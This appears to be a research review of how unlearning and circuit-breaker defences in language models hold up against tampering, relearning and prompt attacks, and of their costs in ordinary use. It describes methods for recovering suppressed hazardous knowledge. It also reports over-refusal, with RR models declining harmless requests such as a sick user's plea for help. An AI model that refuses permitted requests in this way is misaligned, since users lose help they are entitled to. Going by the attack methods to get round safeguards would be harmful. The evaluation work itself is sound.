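In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison that includes both RR and LAT. They used eight methods to train the chat version of Llama-3-8B to forget hazardous biology, with 1,600 texts from WMDP's forget set and up to 1,600 from Wikitext. They saved eight checkpoints per method during training and added one public model, for a total of 65 models.

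Three of the methods were RR, RMU, and the combination of RMU and LAT from Sheshadri and colleagues. A fourth, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The other four were:

- RepNoise, which trains the activations on harmful text to resemble random noise
- ELM, which trains the model to write about the subject as if it knew little about it
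- TAR, which simulates an attacker who retrains the model and trains the model to withstand this
- PB&J, which edits the activations to do as much damage as possible on the forget set and as little as possible elsewhere

To weigh suppression against side effects, Che and colleagues gave each model an unlearning score. Let $W$ and $W'$ be the WMDP biology accuracy before and after unlearning, and $U$ and $U'$ the general utility before and after:

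$$S = \frac{(W - W') - (U - U')}{W - 0.25}$$

Utility is a weighted average of MMLU (a quarter), AGIEval (a quarter) and MT-Bench (half), with MT-Bench rescaled to a 0–1 scale. MT-Bench has the largest weight because it is the only one of the three that tests written answers. The overall score is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model that does no better than guessing on the biology questions and has lost no utility.

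For RR, WMDP accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.26. MMLU fell from 0.64 to 0.61, AGIEval rose from 0.41 to 0.44, and MT-Bench fell from 0.78 to 0.76, so

$$U = \frac{0.64}{4} + \frac{0.41}{4} + \frac{0.78}{2} = 0.6525, \qquad U' = \frac{0.61}{4} + \frac{0.44}{4} + \frac{0.76}{2} = 0.6425$$

$$S = \frac{0.44 - 0.01}{0.45} \approx 0.96$$

This was the best score of the eight, just ahead of ELM's 0.95. On the usual measures, RR is an excellent unlearning method as well as a defence against jailbreaks.

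### What tampering recovered

The unlearning score is measured before any attack. Che and colleagues then tried eleven attacks on each model. Five change only the prompt. The other six require access to the model's internals and either perturb the input embeddings, perturb the activations, delete 15% of the weights, or retrain the model in one of three ways. Each attack had to take the same form for every question, which makes it more likely that a higher score reflects recovered knowledge rather than an attack that forces particular answers.

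The table gives WMDP biology accuracy, in percent, for the version of each model with the best unlearning score. The share regained, calculated from the other figures, is the portion of the accuracy lost in unlearning that the best tampering attack restored.

| Method | Unlearning score | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Share regained | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
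| Original model | 0.00 | 70 | 75 | 71 | – | 0.78 |
| RR | 0.96 | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24 | 38 | 71 | 102% | 0.76 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31 | 32 | 64 | 85% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70% | 0.68 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29 | 30 | 65 | 88% | 0.71 |
| RMU and LAT | 0.73 | 32 | 39 | 64 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19% | 0.12 |

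The best prompt attack raised the score of representation rerouting (RR) by 2 points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether RR removes knowledge or suppresses it, and it strongly suggests suppression.

The harshest attacks retrained the models on papers from the forget set, which might have retaught them some of the biology. A milder attack made a single update on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers, and WMDP accuracy still rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That update can hardly have taught the models so much hazardous biology.

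It is less clear how much retraining the worst cases needed. Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs of up to 50 steps on 400 examples.

TAR was the only method that mostly withstood retraining. Only one of nine fine-tuning settings raised its biology score by more than 10 points. But the model's MT-Bench score had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12, and it often struggled to write fluently, so Che and colleagues do not consider its resistance remarkable. Poor fluency can't fully explain that resistance, though, because gradient difference damaged the model about as badly, with an MT-Bench score of 0.13 and an MMLU score of 0.52 (TAR's was 0.54), and its biology score still rose back to 67%. TAR's training probably did add some real resistance, but it left a model that few people would want to use.

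The three methods with the highest scores after tampering (RR, ELM and gradient difference) trained only LoRA corrections, while the other five changed the original weights directly. This pattern may be a coincidence, since the methods differ in many other ways, but a small correction could well be easier to reverse.

Che and colleagues also ran jailbreak tests on nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B, including the RR model released by Zou and colleagues and a LAT model released by Sheshadri and colleagues. Every safety-trained model was vulnerable to tampering. A judge scored written replies in these tests, so the result doesn't depend on multiple-choice questions.

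Fine-tuning results can matter even to a company that never releases its weights, because Che and colleagues suggest using them as a cautious estimate of what a future prompt attack might achieve. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 biology models, and at least as well on 60 of them as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute that the defences' developers had not seen. For RR the estimate may be much too cautious, given how little the prompts recovered.

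Testing with prompts alone can miss knowledge that retraining would restore. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested eight methods on three model families and described RMU and TAR as robust, while one altered prompt brought ELM's accuracy back to 57.3%. But in the comparison by Che and colleagues, retraining restored most of the score RMU had lost.

### Why latent adversarial training helped in one test only

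Adding LAT to RMU lowered the biology score after retraining in the original tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, but the combination did worse than RMU alone in the later comparison. The two results look less contradictory when the gains are set beside the starting points:

| Biology accuracy (%) | Before retraining or tampering | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 test, RMU | 31.9 | 50.3 | 18.4 |
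| 2024 test, RMU and LAT | 25.0 | 43.0 | 18.0 |
| 2025 test, RMU | 26 | 57 | 31 |
| 2025 test, RMU and LAT | 32 | 64 | 32 |

The 2025 attacks, like the 2024 retraining, restored almost exactly as many points with LAT as without it. LAT did better in 2024 because it had suppressed more knowledge before retraining, and worse in 2025 because it had suppressed less before the attacks.

Che and colleagues don't explain why their LAT model started at a higher score. One possible reason is that they used the same layers, target length and retain weight for RMU with and without LAT. The combination may need different settings, since an adversary that is too strong can stop RMU from working. The base models also differed (Zephyr-7B in 2024, Llama-3-8B in 2025).

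Chance could also explain some of the disagreement. LAT's advantage over RMU alone in the 2024 test was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, and the 2025 table lists one selected version of each method with no error estimate.

The attacks also differed in strength. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained each model on the same two examples, while the later figures come from whichever of many attacks worked best on each model. A method that only slightly slows relearning could look useful under the weaker attack but not the stronger one. Neither study gives good evidence that LAT makes the underlying knowledge harder to restore.

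### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger designed a test that separates recovery from teaching. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Suppose that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning had truly removed the date, the model's final weights would be the same in either case, apart from the randomness of training. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning, and $\mathcal{U}(\theta)$ the weights after it. The definition requires that the two share no information:

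$$I(\mathcal{U}(\theta);\ Y) = 0$$

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly. They make the model unlearn a set of facts that give no clues about one another, retrain it on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. The retraining can't teach the model the tested facts, but it may undo whatever was hiding the whole set.

The three datasets were the years of 20th-century events, questions from unrelated MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions filtered out. Each had 157 questions for testing and 628 others for retraining. The facts were written as plain sentences for unlearning but as multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because real unlearning should not depend on the format.

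The main experiments compared RMU, gradient difference and training on random wrong answers, all on Llama-3-8B. Deeb and Roger measured the result as a ratio:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on other questions by no more than 5%.

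The ratio makes recovery look slightly more complete than it was, because it includes accuracy that guessing alone would produce. For example, if the original model scored 70% after retraining, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored 61.6%. Guessing gives 25%, so the unlearned model would have regained about 81% of the original model's accuracy above chance.

In one series of experiments on the dates of events, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on facts it was supposed to retain fell to 25%. Retraining still restored much of its accuracy on the dates it was supposed to forget.

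As one check on their test, the researchers examined whether retraining could itself teach the tested facts. They invented names and birth years, then retrained a model that had never seen them on some of the pairs. It scored only 31.2% on the held-out birth years, not far above chance.

To check whether the test could detect hidden knowledge, the researchers taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then hid some of those birthdays by training only the second half, while requiring the model to still answer questions about other people's birthdays. The first half had not changed, so it still contained the hidden facts. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35% after hiding, then rose to 83% after retraining on other birthdays from the hidden set.

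Less knowledge returned when Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them with gradient difference or training on wrong answers. The recovery rate was below 35% for both methods, although it stayed high for RMU. If the model had known nearly all the birthdays, a rate that low would be close to what guessing gives. Facts recently learned in fine-tuning may be easier to remove, which fits Jain and colleagues' evidence that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes. Unlearning benchmarks that first teach the model invented facts may therefore overstate how well a method would remove hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

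The test needs independent facts, so it can't easily measure a general skill such as programming. A method could also pass by hiding each fact in a different part of the network, so that recovering some would not help with the rest. Deeb and Roger tested a RepNoise model supplied by its developers, but not RR or LAT. After a thorough search for good settings, retraining the RepNoise model restored as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model gave.

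Later researchers have adopted the design. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses it to evaluate a new method, MCU, and reports markedly lower accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after retraining. MCU changes less prominent components of the activations, which the paper presents as the important ones.

### Text that is only loosely related

An attacker might not have any of the forgotten material. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked how closely the retraining text must relate to what the model forgot to restore that knowledge.

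The first experiments tested whether a model could recover names that its retraining text left out. One model had learned the Harry Potter books and then unlearned them. It was retrained on passages that never mention Hermione Granger, then asked questions whose answer was her name. Another model had unlearned the works of invented authors and was retrained on text that left out one title by each author. In both cases, the missing name or title came back more than 70% of the time if the unlearning had been fairly light, and less often after more unlearning. Recovery of the book titles also declined after about 40 steps of retraining.

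To test whether hazardous knowledge returns, the researchers retrained models on general background from public articles, after checking that it contained no direct answers to the test questions. They removed the answer options from 70 WMDP questions, so the model had to write its own replies, which another language model scored from 1 to 10. In one case, gradient ascent had reduced the average score to 1.27, and retraining raised it to 6.2, close to the original model's level. This is stronger evidence of a usable capability than a multiple-choice score, though the judge mainly rated the quality of the answers and may have missed factual errors.

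Hu and colleagues also report that models unlearned with LoRA are particularly easy to restore. Zephyr-7B's scores fell from 5.9 to between 1.0 and 1.7 after unlearning, then rose to between 5.1 and 5.2 after retraining. But the recovery they report for unlearning without LoRA was at least as large, so these figures don't show how much difference LoRA makes.

A simple experiment with lists of common first names helps explain why retraining on related text can restore unlearned knowledge. A model memorised lists in which "Anthony Mark" kept appearing as a pair, and was then made to unlearn them. After it was retrained on lists that stopped at "Anthony", it became more likely to write "Mark" next, although "Mark" never appeared in the retraining data. Unlearning had made each name less likely without breaking the link between them.

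The strength of that link mattered a great deal. After the longest retraining, the pair came back in 100% of tests when it had appeared seven times in each list, 23% when it had appeared three times, and never when it had appeared once. Less relevant text also worked less well:

| Retraining text | Share of tests in which the pair returned |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English female names | 20% |
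| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| None | 0% |

Other evidence suggests that, at least for some methods, the retraining text doesn't have to be related to the suppressed knowledge. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after RMU and LLMU, another unlearning method. The toy example comes from gradient ascent on memorised names, whereas RMU uses one disturbance to suppress a whole subject, so any training that happens to weaken the disturbance could restore all of that knowledge. This would also fit the recovery that Łucki and colleagues got from harmless examples.

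Hu and colleagues found that retraining a model treated with RMU easily restored its multiple-choice answers, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences about the forgotten material effectively. Recovery also worked much better if the attacker knew which layer RMU had altered.

### When the test teaches the model

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many recovery tests don't prove what researchers think they do, partly because retraining may give the model new information. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark of invented authors, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of those authors. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about the authors beforehand. The questions must therefore contain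 patterns that help a model guess the answers. An unlearned model could learn the same patterns during retraining and appear to recover suppressed knowledge.

Feng and colleagues raise a similar objection to optimised prompts. The attack by Łucki and colleagues placed 100 tokens in front of each question and reached nearly 55% accuracy on WMDP biology. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a prompt can hold roughly

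$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

while giving the right option for 55% of about 1,300 questions takes roughly

$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

The prompt could therefore hold enough information to supply the answers. But Łucki and colleagues had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so it was unlikely to have picked up the answers to more than a thousand others.

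Feng and colleagues support the objection with an experiment. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it overfitted, then used that copy to find a prompt that raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. This shows that a prompt can improve a model's score even when the model has not undergone unlearning. The prompt may have carried over some answers from the overfitted copy, or it may have helped the original model use what it already knew.

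Their other main objection is to how researchers score the answers. A model can answer a multiple-choice question by giving the highest probability to either the letter or the text of the right option. After retraining, unlearned models recovered their biology scores when Feng and colleagues scored the letters, but not when they scored the text, particularly after unlearning with NPO. With the optimised prompt, accuracy was also higher by letter (53.9%) than when the model had to write the answer (26.3%). Retraining also tended to work faster if its data had the same format as the unlearning data.

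These objections affect some results much more than others:

- The directional ablation by Łucki and colleagues is safe from the first objection, because it involves no training and no optimised prompt.
- Deeb and Roger have a direct control for the invented birthdays. The control doesn't cover their results on pretrained facts, though the filtering and the choice of unrelated subjects should limit any leakage.
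- Hu and colleagues recovered specific names and titles that were missing from the retraining text, which a model could hardly guess from general patterns.
- The highest scores in the comparison by Che and colleagues are more exposed, because some attacks trained on hazardous papers and there was no control model. The jump after a single step on harmless papers is harder to explain away.

The scoring objection is more serious for RMU and RR. Most of the evidence that hazardous biology knowledge returns after these methods comes from multiple-choice tests, and Hu and colleagues had trouble getting an RMU model to write the material it was trained to forget. The knowledge may still be in the weights, as the ablation results indicate for RMU, but we know less about how quickly an attacker could get useful explanations from such a model.

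### When a model resists because it no longer works

Slow recovery does not always mean that unlearning removed the knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) show why in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They retrained eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 50 documents from the forget set, then compared the recovered accuracy with how much unlearning had changed each model internally.

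Their main internal measure asks which weights matter for predicting a given text. For each weight, they calculate how steeply the loss on the text changes when the weight changes, square that value and average it over the texts. Let $F$ be the resulting list of values, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $\theta'$ the weights after it. The shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert F(\theta) - F(\theta')\rVert}{\lVert F(\theta)\rVert} \times 100\%$$

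A well-targeted method should produce a large shift on hazardous text and a small one on general text. The table shows both shifts for six of the methods, with accuracy in percent. Adaptive RMU is Dang and colleagues' variant of RMU, and ATU is another recent unlearning method.

| Method | Shift on hazardous text | Shift on general text | General MMLU questions | WMDP biology, before → after retraining |
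|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| ATU | 0.03 | 0.21 | 65.7 | 69.8 → 70.5 |
| RMU | 7.05 | 0.24 | 64.7 | 32.9 → 69.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43 | 0.50 | 61.4 | 26.9 → 68.7 |
| NPO | 6.06 | 1.85 | 62.9 | 52.9 → 69.4 |
| Gradient difference | 2.81 | 11.40 | 24.0 | 24.7 → 27.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17 | 15.26 | 26.8 | 24.7 → 24.7 |

The least knowledge came back after gradient ascent, because it had damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer general questions better than chance. ATU also left almost nothing to recover, because it had barely changed the model. A low recovery figure is therefore hard to interpret without the biology score before retraining and a measure of general ability.

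The models that still worked recovered nearly all of the suppressed knowledge after retraining. Retraining also raised the RMU model's accuracy on harmless biology and virology questions from 60.0% back to the original 77.5%. The question set was small, but the result fits the idea that RMU blocks a whole region of knowledge and that retraining removes the block.

The objection from Feng and colleagues applies here, because the 50 documents came from the forget set and may have taught the models something. But two results are easier to explain by a return of old knowledge than by new learning. The same documents raised the nearly unchanged ATU model's score by less than one point, and the RMU and NPO models started 20 points apart but both ended within half a point of the original score. However, all of these models used LoRA for both unlearning and retraining, which may have made the changes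 easier to reverse.

The same settings did not suppress biology knowledge in Qwen3-32B, a newer, larger model with 32 billion parameters. Its biology score was 83.0% after RMU, slightly above the original 81.5%, so there was no suppression for retraining to undo. Ataee and Triantafillou used fixed settings, but RMU needs tuning for each model, so this result doesn't show that RMU can't work at that size.

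A model may still contain hazardous knowledge even after its general performance collapses. Gradient ascent reduced Zephyr-7B to chance on both hazardous and general questions, but the same brief retraining recovered an average of 16.5 points on the hazardous ones.

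## What the defences cost in ordinary use

TAR and gradient ascent damaged their models so badly that any general benchmark shows it. RR, RMU and LAT usually do far less damage overall, and much of it is to the model's performance on harmless text that resembles the text they suppress. General benchmarks include little text of this kind, which is partly why researchers disagree about how much damage these methods do.

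### Why the damage spreads

A hazardous paper on a virus and a school lesson on vaccines share much of their vocabulary and biology, so a model's activations on the two have a lot in common. A weight change that disrupts the model's activations on the paper will therefore tend to disrupt those on the lesson too.

A single weight matrix is enough to show this. Suppose its input has three entries, for virus biology, hazardous detail and everyday prose. A hazardous text gives the input $x_f = (4, 3, 0)$, a vaccine lesson gives $(4, 0, 3)$, and an article on local history gives $(0, 0, 5)$. The smallest weight change that shifts the output on the hazardous text by a vector $v$ is

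$$\Delta W = \frac{v\,x_f^{\top}}{\lVert x_f \rVert^2}$$

It shifts the output on any other input $x$ by $v$ times $(x_f \cdot x)/\lVert x_f \rVert^2$. This factor is 0 for the local history article and $16/25 = 0.64$ for the vaccine lesson, so the output on the lesson shifts 64% as far as the output on the hazardous text.

If the retain set held only local history, the retain loss would stay at zero throughout training. With the vaccine lesson added, training would have to rely on the second entry alone, the only one the hazardous text doesn't share with the retained texts. This works because the hazardous text has its own entry, but real hazardous text may differ from harmless text only in how it combines the same facts, which would make the two much harder to separate.

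The same thing seems to happen in real networks, even though they aren't linear. When Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia articles as RMU's retain set, the model's score on ordinary virology questions fell to about the level of guessing.

### Benchmark scores that barely move

On general benchmarks, RR costs very little. Zou and colleagues reported these scores for Llama-3-8B:

| Benchmark | Original | RR |
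|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| MMLU | 65.6 | 65.0 |
| ARC (school science) | 62.0 | 61.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 78.6 | 76.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.6 | 78.5 |
| Open LLM average (the last six) | 68.8 | 68.3 |

RR lowered Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score from 7.60 to 7.53 and left its Open LLM average at 65.4. Within that average, HellaSwag fell by 2.2 points, but small gains on other benchmarks offset the loss. The versions of RR for images and tool calls also kept general scores within about a point of the original models' scores or improved on them.

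An average over many subjects can hide a serious loss in a few of them. If MMLU's 57 subjects counted equally, a model that lost 25 points in only two would lose 0.9 points overall. Benchmarks like MMLU also consist mostly of exam-style questions, few of which sound dangerous, so they can't show whether a model has started to refuse harmless questions about drugs or explosives. LAT, for example, often changes MMLU by only a point or two while making a model refuse many more harmless prompts.

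### The dispute over refusals

Zou and colleagues checked for over-refusal by counting how many of 500 harmless English requests from real conversations in WildChat each model refused. RR raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 2.2% (11 requests) to 6.2% (31 requests), and Mistral-7B's from 2.0% to 3.4%. They noted that Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%.

Shortly after the release of the circuit-breaker models, the research group Confirm Labs published a much worse figure in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*. Circuit breaking raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% on prompts from *OR-Bench*. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) had generated these harmless requests automatically to provoke refusals.

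One reader replied that refusing such prompts may not be much of a flaw, because they look suspicious. The reader's example was a request for help installing Python "without unauthorized access". An honest user would seldom phrase it that way. Confirm Labs then ran both tests on several models, using 200 WildChat requests:

| Refusals of harmless requests (%) | WildChat | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
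| Llama-3-8B | 5.5 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B with RR | 9 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The WildChat results roughly agree with those of Zou and colleagues, but the comparison with Claude is quite different on OR-Bench. After reading the refused WildChat prompts, the Confirm Labs researcher concluded that most of the refusals were unrelated to danger. Claude often declined to write about copyrighted characters, for instance, or asked for clarification, which the automated judge counted as a refusal. WildChat is therefore a poor measure of how a model treats sensitive subjects, though it gives a reasonable estimate of how often an average user meets a refusal.

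The RR model also refused some harmless requests. It declined to help someone who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". When a user mentioned a neighbour who dealt drugs and liked explosives, it said it couldn't help with illegal activities, whereas the original model expressed sympathy. Confirm Labs suspected that RR had made the model react to particular words. Sensitivity to those words can't be the whole explanation, because the model also rejected a euphemistic question about killing one's boss and harmful requests translated into French.

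Confirm Labs' further objection seems to me more important for judging RR as a defence. The easiest way to make a model harder to attack is to make it refuse more, so some of RR's apparent robustness may come from a stricter boundary between acceptable and unacceptable prompts. *OR-Bench* shows the same trade-off across 32 models, most of which reject toxic prompts but also refuse harmless ones. Confirm Labs still considered circuit breakers a major step forward.

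The objection also applies to RR's advantage over probes, because Zou and colleagues matched the two on WildChat refusals. If they had matched refusal rates on OR-Bench instead, the probes might have been allowed to flag far more replies and so stop more attacks. Whether the probes would then have stopped as many attacks as RR depends on how many OR-Bench prompts they were already flagging, which Zou and colleagues did not measure.

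### Training on harmless text near the boundary

X-Boundary, the method that Lu and colleagues built on RR, provides a fairly direct test of whether over-refusal is an unavoidable result of robustness. If it is, reducing over-refusal would let more attacks through.

In a plot of an RR model's activations, some harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as a question about what methamphetamine does to the body, lay among the harmful ones. The model may therefore treat both as harmful.

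X-Boundary keeps both of RR's losses and makes two additions. The retain set gains up to 500 harmless prompts of this kind, taken from OR-Bench's larger collection, with helpful answers written by GPT-4o. A new loss then separates refusals from these examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{separate} = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h'_r,\ h_b)\big)$$

Here $h'_r$ is the tuned model's activation on a refusal, and $h_b$ is the original model's activation on a harmless prompt with its helpful answer. The loss reaches zero when the two are at right angles. It acts on refusals because RR puts most harmful activations among the refusal activations, so moving the refusal activations away from those for harmless text moves the harmful ones too.

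The table compares X-Boundary with RR when both train on harmful multi-turn conversations. The attack column averages the success rates of ActorAttack, RedQueen and Crescendo, and the refusal column averages the refusal rates on four sets of harmless prompts. Both averages are calculated from the individual results.

| Model | Attack success: original / RR / X-Boundary (%) | Refusals of harmless prompts: original / RR / X-Boundary (%) |
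|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.2 / 9.0 / 9.2 | 9.4 / 34.8 / 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2 / 11.0 / 13.7 | 8.2 / 31.1 / 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.2 / 12.8 / 14.5 | 12.1 / 45.6 / 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.0 / 12.0 / 14.0 | 4.8 / 47.8 / 7.8 |

X-Boundary cut refusals by 20 points on Llama-3-8B and by 40 on Qwen2.5-14B, while attack success rose by less than three points on every model. Most of RR's extra refusals therefore did little to stop these attacks. This answers part of the Confirm Labs objection, though only for three kinds of multi-turn attack.

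One of the four sets, OR-Bench, has the same source as the added training prompts. Lu and colleagues removed overlapping examples, but results on that set still favour X-Boundary. XSTest and OKTest use prompts written by people, and Llama-3-8B's refusal rate also fell sharply there, from 23.6% to 8.4% on XSTest and from 27.7% to 14.0% on OKTest. On the fourth set, PHTest, the X-Boundary model still refused 28.7% of prompts, about twice the original rate.

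The multi-turn data caused much of the over-refusal. On Llama-3-8B, RR with single-turn data alone gave an average refusal rate of 17.1%, and adding harmful conversations raised it to 34.8%. Putting harmless examples in the retain set lowered the rate to 19.8%, and the separation loss lowered it to 14.8%.

With single-turn data, refusals on OR-Bench rose from 8.0% to 14.3%, a much smaller increase than Confirm Labs found. The two groups used different prompt samples and training runs, so 38.5% is the rate for one released model, and a developer who trains RR again may get a quite different one.

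X-Boundary also worked on a model that RR hardly protected. On a version of Llama-8B trained to reason at length, compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 55.4% to 52.8% with RR and to 13.3% with X-Boundary. The average refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 1.9% to 6.2%. The model's reasoning on competition mathematics also became about 15% shorter, but its score did not fall.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

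A model can also answer a harmless question incorrectly. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how far this damage extends. They used a language model to find the topic behind each WMDP biology question, retrieved Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from that topic, and generated five multiple-choice questions about each article, for a total of 352,961 questions around 584 topics. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, the nearby articles include one on the anthrax bacterium, and a more distant one covers a data leak at a genetic testing company.

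For each distance $d$, they averaged the accuracy a model had lost:

$$R(d) = \text{average of }\big(\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}\big)\ \text{over concepts at distance } d$$

In tests on the public models from the comparison by Che and colleagues, all eight methods, including RR, reduced accuracy most on topics close to the target. For nearly all of them, the damage faded with distance. With TAR and gradient difference, accuracy stayed low even on distant topics. The curves of accuracy against distance were nearly identical on models from three other families, so the pattern seems to come from the method rather than the model.

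Some of this loss is intended, because questions closely related to one about bioweapons may be hazardous themselves. Nobody has agreed on how far from the hazardous topic the loss should extend. But a developer who checks only WMDP and MMLU measures the loss on hazardous topics and on general knowledge, and misses any loss on the topics in between.

Accuracy fell much more on the WMDP questions than on differently worded questions about the same topics. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods suppress particular phrasings but leave the concept intact. I'm less sure, because the models had trained on biology papers, not on the WMDP questions, and the other questions, drawn from Wikipedia, may be easier.

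In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked at written answers instead. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the forget set doesn't contain the answer. They tested four unlearning methods, including RMU. For RMU, they took five keywords from each of 200 hazardous biology texts and wrote harmless questions around them. They also used reinforcement learning to train a second model to find holes further from those texts, with the highest reward for valid questions that produced gibberish.

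As many as 75.2% of the questions built from keywords got the lowest possible score, 1 out of 10, as did up to 98.7% of those found by the search. The search kept only the prompts that had earned the top reward, so the second figure shows that such failures exist but is almost no guide to how often a user would encounter one. The first figure is closer to a failure rate, but only for questions deliberately kept close to the forgotten text.

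Ko and colleagues tried to repair the holes by adding them to the retain set and unlearning again. Restoring the harmless answers worked against suppressing the harmful ones, and new holes appeared elsewhere. This may be because, as in the linear example, each retained text constrains the weights only for inputs that overlap with it.

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that accept images. It defines a hole as damage to harmless inputs whose activations are close to those of the forget set. The damage is harder to map in these models because a hole can come from the text, the image or the combination of the two.

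### Harmless questions that contain a forget-set term

A single word is sometimes enough to cause trouble. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in WMDP's forget set. The questions usually had nothing to do with viruses.

On Zephyr-7B, RMU and two of its variants reduced accuracy by an average of 23.3% relative to the original model. Six methods based on preference training, including versions of NPO and DPO, reduced it by an average of 43.3%. The worst of the six reduced it by 58.4%, which would bring a model that starts near 58% accuracy down to the level of guessing.

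Unlearning trains the model to produce a disrupted activation whenever the input contains hazardous text, and the model partly learns to do so in response to individual terms. A forget-set term then makes the model's answers worse, even in a question that has nothing to do with the forget set. The paper compares this to a backdoor, with the term acting as the trigger, though the effect is unintentional and gives the model no new ability.

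The proposed remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, changes only the retain loss. Normally that loss keeps the tuned model's activations on harmless text close to the original model's. The remedy first adds a little random noise to the original model's activations at one layer, so the tuned model learns to tolerate small disturbances on harmless text. This needs no extra passes through the model.

The paper also estimates how likely the remedy is to work on a given question. Let $\eta$ be the variance of the disturbance that the term causes, $\nu$ the variance of the added noise, and $r$ how many times more sensitive the loss becomes when the term is present. The probability that the term no longer increases the loss is approximately

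$$P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt{\eta/\nu}}{1 + r}\right)$$

With $\eta = \nu$ and $r = 1$, this gives 0.35. Quadrupling the noise variance raises it to 0.42, and no amount of noise can raise it above 0.5. This is a weak guarantee, and the derivation assumes a small, random disturbance, so the measured results are better evidence.

The noise recovered an average of 66.3% of the lost accuracy for RMU and its variants, but only 34.2% for RMU itself. For the preference methods, it recovered an average of 51.7%, with a range of 18.5% to 91.4%. Scores on WMDP and on unmodified MMLU stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, more noise made the answers worse again.

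These results are for unlearning methods, and the paper did not test RR. The RR model's refusal to sympathise about a dangerous neighbour looks like a related failure, although the model refused instead of giving a wrong answer.

### Side effects of the new direction

RMU's random direction is unlikely to correspond to any concept in the model, but other methods, such as LUNAR, use a meaningful one. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the choice of direction affects the model's behaviour outside the forget set.

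They trained a probe to distinguish, for example, true answers from false ones, and used its weights as a direction $w$ of length one. They then moved each forget-set activation $h$ towards $h + c\,w$, while keeping activations on general Wikipedia text in place. The forget set was WMDP's biology and cybersecurity text, so the model was not explicitly trained to change how truthful or positive it was elsewhere.

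Both changed. The first two rows show accuracy on TruthfulQA after moving hazardous activations towards truth. The last two rows show how often the model labelled a negative review as positive after moving those activations towards positive sentiment.

| | Original | Random direction | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | 28.2 | 28.6 | 34.1 |
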